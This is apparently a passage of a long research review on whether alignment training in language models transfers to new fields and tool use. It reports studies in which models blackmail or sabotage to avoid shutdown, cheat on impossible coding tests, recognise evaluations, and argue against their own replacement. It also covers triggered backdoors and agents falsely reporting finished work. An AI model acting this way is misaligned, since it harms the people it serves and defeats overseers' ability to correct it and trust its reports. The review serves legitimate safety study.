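If training on one kind of misconduct can make a model behave worse in general, rewarding one kind of good conduct might make it behave better in general. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation called for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, and had its own criteria for a good response. Caution, for example, might mean helping a patient come off a medicine safely or introducing a risky software update in stages.

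They then trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. These conversations made up 5 per cent of one model's training data, while the baseline model had only ordinary data. The first model beat the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations, most of which other researchers had built for other purposes. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

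Because the training data covered twelve fields, some of the evaluations may have been quite close to it. In a stricter experiment, the special 5 per cent consisted entirely of conversations about health. The researchers published individual results for four evaluations outside health, on which higher scores are better.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training | Statistically significant? |
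|---|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No (p = 0.27) |

The health-only model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Fourteen of the gains were significant, and so was one decline.

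The coding result is the most striking, because advising patients has little in common with programming. No legitimate program can pass the tests, so a model that passes them must have cheated. The health-only model cheated less often than the baseline, but its score of 0.400 suggests it still cheated on most tasks. The improvement on general misalignment could easily be due to chance, since a difference of that size would appear about a quarter of the time if the training had no effect. This weakens the case for seeing the experiment as emergent misalignment in reverse, though a baseline of 0.840 also left limited room for improvement.

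The significance tests account for variation in scores between test cases, but not between training runs. If OpenAI repeated the training from the start, the new pair of models might show a somewhat different list of gains and losses.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations, mostly with the model trained on all twelve fields. One was that the new conversations helped simply because they were more varied than the usual data. As an active control, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good conduct improved significantly on seven.

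A model could also score well by refusing to do anything risky. Refusals did rise, from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday conversations. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The training may have taught the model to recognise tests and behave well on them, and this is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real use of OpenAI's products, which should look less like a test. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for all 53. The benefit to ordinary users may therefore be smaller than the headline result suggests.

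How far the conduct transferred is also open to dispute. A truthful answer about a drug and an honest report about a piece of code may depend on the same tendency towards honesty, in which case the health conversations and the coding evaluation have more in common than their subjects suggest. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this as part of their hypothesis that much of good conduct depends on a few broad tendencies, which training in any subject can strengthen. They also tested transfer in the opposite direction and found that a model whose special training excluded health and science still improved on health evaluations, including some that doctors had helped to design.

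### Predicting one evaluation from another

If a few broad tendencies determined how well models behave, a model that did well on one evaluation should usually do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations, including tests of cheating, flattery, factual accuracy and secret rule-breaking. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, about half what Hartshorne and May found between different kinds of dishonesty in schoolchildren.

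The correlation is unlikely to be an accident. When the researchers shuffled the results at random, the average correlation nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029. A single underlying factor accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation in the real results, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 per cent in the shuffled ones. So the models' scores have something in common, but most of the variation is specific to particular evaluations. Someone who knew only a model's rank on flattery could say very little about its rank on cheating.

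Some evaluations were much better predictors than others. The researchers' own test of beneficial traits had an average correlation of 0.25 with the other evaluations, and 0.84 with one deception benchmark. These correlations may partly reflect general progress, because OpenAI's newer models did better than its older ones on the traits test.

Weak correlations are compatible with the health results. In that experiment, the two models had the same training apart from 5 per cent of the data, so any broad effect of the health conversations could be detected. Released models differ in many ways. OpenAI might have worked hard on reducing flattery in one model and cheating in the next, which would weaken the correlation between flattery and cheating even if each improvement spread a little. But the weak correlations are a reason not to test a model on one kind of conduct and assume that the rest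 is equally good.

### Good conduct in chat, blackmail with tools

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found an important case in which good conduct did not carry over. They gave models fictional dilemmas in which a model handling a company's email discovers that the company plans to shut it down, and also finds compromising information about an engineer. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes responded with blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude's failure mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools for taking action. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but it did not prepare Claude to act well when using tools.

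They considered two other explanations: that Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or that the behaviour had spread from training in other abilities. If either were right, we would expect misconduct to increase as reinforcement learning went on, but the models' alignment improved.

Good conduct also depended partly on the name Claude. In one dilemma where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, although it often misbehaved as Claude too.

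Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why a model's conduct in conversation may be a poor guide to its conduct with tools. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it send messages or run programs. A typical safety test describes a situation in a paragraph and asks what the model would do. An agent in the same situation might receive hundreds of emails, lunch plans and policy documents, with the important fact mentioned in passing. Nothing marks the moment as a moral choice, and the agent has far more options than the two or three in a questionnaire. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think training in conversations has the same weakness, but they call their evidence preliminary and say the question remains open.

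Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. In separate experiments, training on cases like the test reduced misconduct on the test but did not improve the results of automated audits, which look for many kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because a good score on the test then no longer indicates that the model behaves well in general.

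Training aimed at a single fault can have broader effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise ways of reducing ten faults, including deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence that a remedy can work beyond the test used to develop it. But reducing deception on a new test by training against deception is nearer transfer than reducing it by training on medicine.

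### Giving reasons as well as examples

Kutasov and colleagues then compared different kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the resulting models misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The table gives sizes in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training | Size of data | Misconduct |
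|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The small improvement in the second row is surprising, since every training example showed an assistant turning down the kind of temptation used in the test. For the third row, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions, such as being open about its uncertainty and opposing deception, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant in these examples was more likely to discuss why the tempting act would be wrong, while the assistant in the plain examples might just continue its work.

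These first two kinds of data closely resemble the test, so they are weak evidence about far transfer. The advice data is better evidence because it differs more from the test. In it, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight, and the assistant helps the user think it through. In the test, the model faces the dilemma itself and has tools it could use to do harm. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's audit, where training on the similar dilemmas had not improved results.

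Both the advice and the test concern whether a good goal justifies improper means. The experiment therefore shows that Claude's conduct can carry over from advising to acting when the moral problem is similar. It does not show that advice about such dilemmas would make a model less inclined to flatter people.

The quality of the examples also mattered a great deal. In the last stage of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to bring it closer to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that stage, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no additional training. The successful examples therefore differed from the others in more than whether they included reasons, so we can't be sure how much of the benefit came from the reasons.

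de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, examined the role of reasons with a much simpler habit. They fine-tuned a small model on mathematics problems whose final answers appeared in a box. Then they asked about other things, such as what present to buy, and counted how often the model put its answer in a box.

| Training examples | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
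|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| Boxed answers plus a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its answers | 94.5% |
| Boxed answers plus a neutral sentence about the question being one of a larger set | 62.5% |

Stating the general policy made the habit spread almost everywhere. But a sentence that did not mention boxes had more than half of that effect, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Other neutral sentences worked less well, with the weakest reaching 21.5 per cent. If irrelevant text can help a habit spread this much, some of the apparent effect of reasons in other experiments may have a different cause. The "reason" here was also only a statement of the rule and didn't explain why anyone would want boxed answers.

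In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained models to consider animal suffering when giving advice about food, pets and pests. Models whose training examples gave moral reasons expressed more concern for animals on new topics than models whose examples recommended the same things for practical reasons. The habit spread only to topics where it was relevant, and the models did not start mentioning animals in answers about programming.

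Explicit reasons had a similar effect on an undesirable habit. In new situations, models argued most strongly against their own replacement when their training examples had explained why a model's continued operation was worth protecting. Giving reasons may therefore help bad conduct spread as readily as good conduct.

### Teaching a model what its rules are for

A set of examples can fit more than one principle, much as ten years of correct accounts could come from a love of truth or a fear of auditors. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by fine-tuning two copies of a small model on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents that explained these preferences by saying that the assistant valued affordable things, and the other on documents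 saying that it valued American things.

The two copies behaved differently on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the cheese conversations were the same, the earlier documents must have determined which principle the model learned from those conversations.

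Li and colleagues call this method model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then tested the method on more serious conduct. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations, but in the test the model was in charge of a company's email and could do harm to avoid being replaced.

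| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations that include the assistant's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the model spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Good conduct learned in simple conversations therefore carried over to work with tools once the model had also trained on documents explaining the purpose of that conduct. Training on only the documents or only the conversations gave much worse results. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on reasoning caught up when given far more conversations, up to 80,000, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. For that model, the documents seem mainly to have reduced the amount of training data needed rather than made a new kind of transfer possible, although a harder test might again show a difference between the two methods.

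The same researchers compared three specs containing the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many more detailed rules, at the same length as the second. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the detailed rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

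### When the effect fades with distance

OpenAI had tried a related method with much less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which it published in March 2026, compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well when they have a chance to misbehave. The documents included invented news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. The second trained on similar documents in which the AI systems behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

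The researchers tested the copies at increasing distances from the documents:

| Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions used in creating the documents | Good examples best, bad examples worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from a textbook on AI safety | Same order, smaller differences |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples mostly about equal, and both at least as good as neither |
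| Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

We would expect this if training spreads only to similar tasks. The results for conversations are stranger, because on one evaluation the copy trained on stories about bad AI systems behaved better than the copy trained on stories about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of story may have made the subject of alignment more prominent for the model.

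These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Li and colleagues used documents explaining the values the model itself was supposed to have, while OpenAI used stories about other AI systems. Li and colleagues also followed the documents with examples of good conduct, and found that the documents had little effect without them. OpenAI followed its stories with mathematics and programming.

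Kutasov and colleagues' results fall between the two. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AI systems, then on a general set of conversations. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the stories were related to blackmail. OpenAI's documents also made a substantial difference on its blackmail test, one of two conversational evaluations where they did, and the copy of the model trained on good examples did best. The two companies' results on blackmail are therefore closer than their overall conclusions suggest. On most of OpenAI's many other evaluations, however, the content of the stories made no consistent difference.

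Variety in training seems to help conduct carry over. Anthropic's older safety exercises covered many topics but had much the same form, with a user making a harmful request in a chat. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to some of these exercises. The tools were never useful and the requests stayed the same, but the model still improved faster on the fictional dilemmas, in which tools did matter. The improvement was small, but it suggests that part of the original gap came from how the exercises looked, not from anything the model still had to learn about right and wrong.

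### Whether good conduct survives more training

Developers keep training their models, and companies that use them often fine-tune them further, so good conduct also has to survive this later training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the bad medical advice, one that had already been rewarded for good conduct and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how much each version's scores fell.

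| Evaluation | No reinforcement learning | Earlier rewards for good conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Health answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Health answers for professionals | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the second model's other conduct worsened much less than the first's. The comparison can't show that the rewards for good conduct were responsible, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a long period of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks might have protected the model just as well.

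Another experiment avoided this problem by comparing the trained model with the baseline given the same amount of reinforcement learning. The researchers instructed both models to give misleading medical guidance. On five evaluations of physical and mental health, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. When the instructions asked for careful guidance, both improved by about the same amount, so the trained model had not just become less responsive to instructions.

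Harmless training can also undo good conduct. De la Fuente and Conmy took a model that Li and colleagues had trained to behave well and found that fine-tuning it on ordinary material could remove the good behaviour while leaving its other abilities intact. The behaviour lasted better if the model had first trained on documents about its spec, or if the original training had included some of the model's own ordinary answers. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but their exercises were designed to make the model less harmful and so were likely to reinforce what it had learned. Months of training on programming might be a harder test.

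In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another group at Anthropic was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team studies how models work internally and investigates why they misbehave. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their rules forbade.

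Lindsey's statement is a judgment in a description of research plans, not a new experimental result, and a team that investigates failures will see many of them. It is still important evidence, because the failures happened after Anthropic had adopted the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for its released models. It is also compatible with OpenAI's results for health. A model can improve on 17 of 19 evaluations and still cheat on most of the impossible coding tasks, and someone who investigates its cheating will mainly see how little the training changed.

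## How far findings about people apply to AI systems

A model trained to write insecure code went on to recommend enslaving humanity. Someone who had read only the research on people would hardly have predicted this. People mostly get better at what they practise, and language models also learn from examples and feedback. That reader might therefore have expected alignment training to change a model's behaviour mostly in narrow contexts, so that good conduct learned in one field would mostly stay there.

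This argument assumes that people and models learn alike in the respects that affect transfer. Researchers have also used this kind of analogy to support more hopeful expectations. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites neuroscience research as showing that mathematics strengthens people's general reasoning, and asks whether it could do the same for language models. Thorndike's school studies suggest that the benefit to people is small at best. We need evidence about models themselves, because they differ from people in ways that could make transfer wider or narrower.

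### Ability and conduct

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish what a model would usually succeed at if it tried (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities). A model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon but refuse to do so. Similarly, a model that resorts to blackmail in a test could probably explain in a chat why blackmail is wrong. Most transfer experiments with people measured capabilities, because the participants were trying to succeed.

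A model's conduct can get worse as its abilities improve. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models only on mathematics problems with long worked solutions. The models got better at programming and science questions, but also became more likely to answer harmful requests. They first justified answering, for example by saying it was "for educational purposes". The decline in safety was much smaller when the training solutions left out the long reasoning. So an improvement in a model's reasoning in a new field is not evidence that its conduct there has improved.

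### Choosing among characters

A new bookkeeper has one character, which her work may slowly change. Before fine-tuning begins, a language model has already learned from its training text to imitate honest accountants, swindlers and fictional robots. Fine-tuning may therefore do less to build good conduct than to select which of these characters the model imitates.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this idea into a theory. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a story or an argument requires predicting what the people in it will say. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, who answers the user. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, this refinement stays roughly within the range of characters the model could already simulate.

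The theory could explain emergent misalignment. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. A subversive or malicious character might cheat, so the training made such a character more likely in other situations too. When the instructions explicitly asked for cheating, Claude no longer expressed this desire. Anthropic compares this with the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

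This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results. A character who cheats on a test could also be lazy, or desperate to please, and the theory needs to predict which character the training will select. Anthropic is also unsure whether training gives models goals that don't belong to any persona, and whether the theory will still hold as developers do more training after pretraining.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested a similar idea directly. A latent variable is something researchers can't observe but infer from a pattern, like the general factor that Burton looked for in schoolchildren's honesty. Su and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on advice about health, careers or car maintenance from an assistant with one of three characters: evil, flattering, or prone to inventing facts. For comparison, they trained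 other copies on advice that was simply incorrect.

The models trained on evil advice showed much more harmful intent than those trained on incorrect advice, which showed almost none. Training on evil advice hardly changed scores on a broad test of knowledge, while training on incorrect advice lowered them. The characters also appeared in fields outside the training data, though the evil one appeared less strongly than the other two. But all three fields involved giving advice, so this is nearer transfer than transfer from advice to work with tools would be. The near-absence of harm after incorrect advice differs from OpenAI's result with bad medical advice, perhaps because the models or the advice differed.

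A second experiment showed that a character can spread widely and still stay hidden. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 harmful answers to questions that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 good answers to the same questions without the trigger. The models behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared, so an evaluation without it would have missed the problem.

### A measurable common element

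If training changes a model's character, we would like to know beforehand which other conduct will change with it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), using 66 values from Claude's constitution. They trained copies of four open models on one value each, drawn from 49 of the values, and tested every copy on all 66. The tests used 11,188 scenarios in which two values called for different actions.

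The score for each effect is the share of the remaining gap that the training closed. Suppose a model acts fairly in 60 per cent of the relevant scenarios, and in 80 per cent after training on honesty. The training has closed half of the 40-point gap between 60 and 100 per cent, so the score is 0.5. A negative score would mean the model had become less fair.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these scores from how similar the values were. One method compared written descriptions of the values, and another compared the models' internal activity. For each value, they subtracted the average activity for responses that opposed it from the average for responses that supported it. This gives a list of numbers called a persona vector, and two values count as similar if their vectors point in similar directions.

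How alike two values sound is almost no guide to whether training on one will affect the other. Similarity between their descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effects of training, while the best methods based on internal activity reached 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89.

The internal pattern that two values share plays much the same role here as Thorndike's identical elements. It avoids the risk of circularity because Liu and colleagues measured the similarity separately and used it to predict the transfer, so the prediction could have failed. The correlation was 0.45, which leaves most of the differences in transfer unexplained.

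A shared pattern could explain both wide and narrow effects. Behaviors that depend on the same pattern should change together, even in fields as different as medicine and programming. Behavior in a situation that evokes a different pattern may not change, which might be why Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one dilemma when the AI in the story had another name. The effects of training can also spread in unwanted ways. Liu and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and others in which models trained to be warmer flattered users more and made more factual errors.

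The pattern may also affect how well good conduct withstands pressure. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message that violated those values into its conversations. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their values afterwards (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions did not clearly predict whether models returned to them.

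### Does reasoning ability spread?

Research on reasoning is closer to the human experiments, because it measures ability. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 existing models trained to reason, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved much in other areas. They also trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, lowered the model's average score from 46 to 21 per cent on tasks such as following instructions. Reinforcement learning raised it from 46 to 53 per cent.

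Later experiments suggest that supervised fine-tuning did badly partly because it had too little training. Ren and colleagues also found poor transfer after one pass through their mathematics data. Over eight passes, performance in several other fields fell at first, then recovered and ended above its starting level. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually uses several attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning often uses one correct solution. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, about 138,000, transfer was about equal. Larger sets of attempts included more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and the models then used these in other fields. People also seem to transfer more of what they learn after varied practice.

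Ren and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of problems a 14-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

| Training | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Broad knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics, short solutions | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 |
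| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 |

The second row works somewhat like an active control group, since any fine-tuning may teach a model to answer in the expected form. Training on Countdown worked better than training on the short mathematics solutions on three of the four tests, although Countdown is only a simple number game. The Countdown solutions included checking an answer and going back after a failed attempt, which are useful in many fields. Weaker models gained less, and seem to have copied the length of the solutions more than the methods.

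Training on other games has helped models too. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports gains of up to 10.5 per cent on reasoning tests after models played games against themselves. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on games raised a small model's average on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that a model trained on chess improved on a mathematics competition and a set of logic puzzles but changed little on other tests. By contrast, a year of chess lessons made no measurable difference to English pupils' mathematics.

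These results don't show that models learn more from games than children do. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning, suggests that such training mainly draws out knowledge a model already has from pretraining, and brings little benefit in fields that pretraining hardly covered. The model in the table had processed a great deal of mathematics before it trained on Countdown, whereas a nine-year-old has no comparable knowledge of mathematics for chess to draw out. Training in one field can also interfere with others. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that mathematics and science were more vulnerable to this than logic and puzzles.

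*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest parallel to identical elements. It tests whether a model gains more from training on the same topic as the test or on the same method. For example, to prepare for probability problems solved by finding a quantity that never changes, one copy of the model trained on counting problems solved by the same method. Another copy trained on probability problems solved by counting one collection in two ways.

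Training on the shared method worked better than training on the same topic in all 40 comparisons, which covered five models and two sets of topics and methods. The average advantage was 10.8 percentage points in the first set and 14.3 in the second, even though the same-topic problems were closer to the test in wording. One model did worse after training on the same topic than it did with no training.

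The models needed no hint, unlike most of Gick and Holyoak's students. But the models had trained on hundreds of examples, while the students had read one story. The researchers also kept only problems that a model naturally solved by the intended method, so the result might be less clear for ordinary mathematics problems.

### Is brittle expertise like overfitting?

Kilov compares expert brittleness to overfitting. The comparison is helpful if it means only that success in familiar cases can hide failure elsewhere. But a program that has overfitted its training examples also fails on new cases of the familiar kind. A radiologist can read the X-rays of patients she has never met, so her failure to find Waldo has a different cause.

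Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess model on more than 500 million positions and the best move in each. They removed from the training data positions that can arise only when a pawn becomes another piece, such as those with three white queens, and then tested the model on these and on stranger boards.

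| Test positions | Legal moves | Matched the chess engine's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90% | 2% |

The model did well on ordinary puzzles, so it had not simply overfitted. It also did well when the pieces were only slightly unusual. The third row understates its performance, because many opening moves are good, and 89 per cent of its choices were among the engine's top ten. On the strangest boards it still followed the rules but showed almost no ability to tell which moves were good. Chess masters similarly lost most of their advantage on random boards.

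Blaming brittleness on overfitting also leads to the wrong remedy, which is to stop training early. Ren and colleagues found that stopping after one pass hurt transfer. They produced clear signs of overfitting only with very aggressive training, and then the models got worse at mathematics too. More practice can therefore help a skill transfer more widely for a time, particularly if the practice is varied.

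### When near transfer passes for far

A high score on an unfamiliar test can come from a narrower skill than the test seems to require. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) questioned claims that language models trained on chess understand the game. Tang built a tiny model that learned only to match puzzle positions with their best moves. It found the right move in 82 per cent of positions from checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, which is more than 100 times larger and was trained on games, commentary and chess websites, found it in 28 per cent.

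A high puzzle score can't establish a broader understanding of chess, because a model that can do nothing but puzzles also gets one. Tang's result doesn't prove that the larger models lack that understanding either, since a specialist may beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. But before calling a result far transfer, researchers can use this method to check whether a deliberately narrow model would pass the same test.

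The same check could apply to conduct. A developer could train one model only to refuse temptations that resemble those in an evaluation. If that model passes, another model's pass is weak evidence of good character. Anthropic found something similar. Training on dilemmas like those in its test reduced misconduct on the test but did not improve results on broader audits.

### How far a test is from the training

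Barnett and Ceci's dimensions help describe what an evaluation leaves out. Suppose a developer trains a model to be honest in short chats about health, then deploys it elsewhere.

| Change | What becomes more distant | Is carry-over a reasonable expectation? |
|---|---|---|
| Chats about law | Field of knowledge | Yes, to some extent |
| Work with email and other tools | Purpose and form of the task, possible actions | Only with training or tests that include tools |
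| A project lasting many hours | Time, demands on memory, feedback | Not from good conduct in short chats |
| Work with no sign of a test | Who seems to be watching | Not from tests that the model can recognise |

The first expectation has the best support, since training on OpenAI's health conversations improved conduct on most evaluations outside health. Even so, a developer should expect conduct to improve but not to become reliably good, because the trained model still cheated on most of the impossible coding tasks.

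Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that safety questionnaires rely on two assumptions. The first is that a model's answers about a situation match what it would do there with tools. The second is that its behaviour in some situations is a guide to its behaviour in others. A model could meet one assumption and fail the other, for example by acting as it said it would in an office but differently in a laboratory. So a developer who adds tools to a single familiar dilemma has tested the first assumption only for that dilemma and hasn't tested the second.

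Long projects give a model more chances to hide a failure and its developers less feedback. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose reports persuaded reviewers that they had finished work they hadn't. This sometimes happened even when the reviewer, another AI, had been told to look for that kind of cheating. The author tentatively suggests that a general habit of playing down problems had spread to how the systems instructed their own reviewers. This is one user's experience, but it concerns work that short tests of honesty don't include.

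A test that a model can recognise may also be closer to its training than it looks. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct on Anthropic's misalignment evaluations, but it had realised that they were tests. The bookkeeper's records have the same weakness as evidence if she knows that an auditor reads every page. Fong and colleagues avoided this problem by telephoning students at home and asking about sports. Developers can come closer to that approach by building evaluations from real use. OpenAI did this for some of its tests, and the average gain on those was less than half as large.
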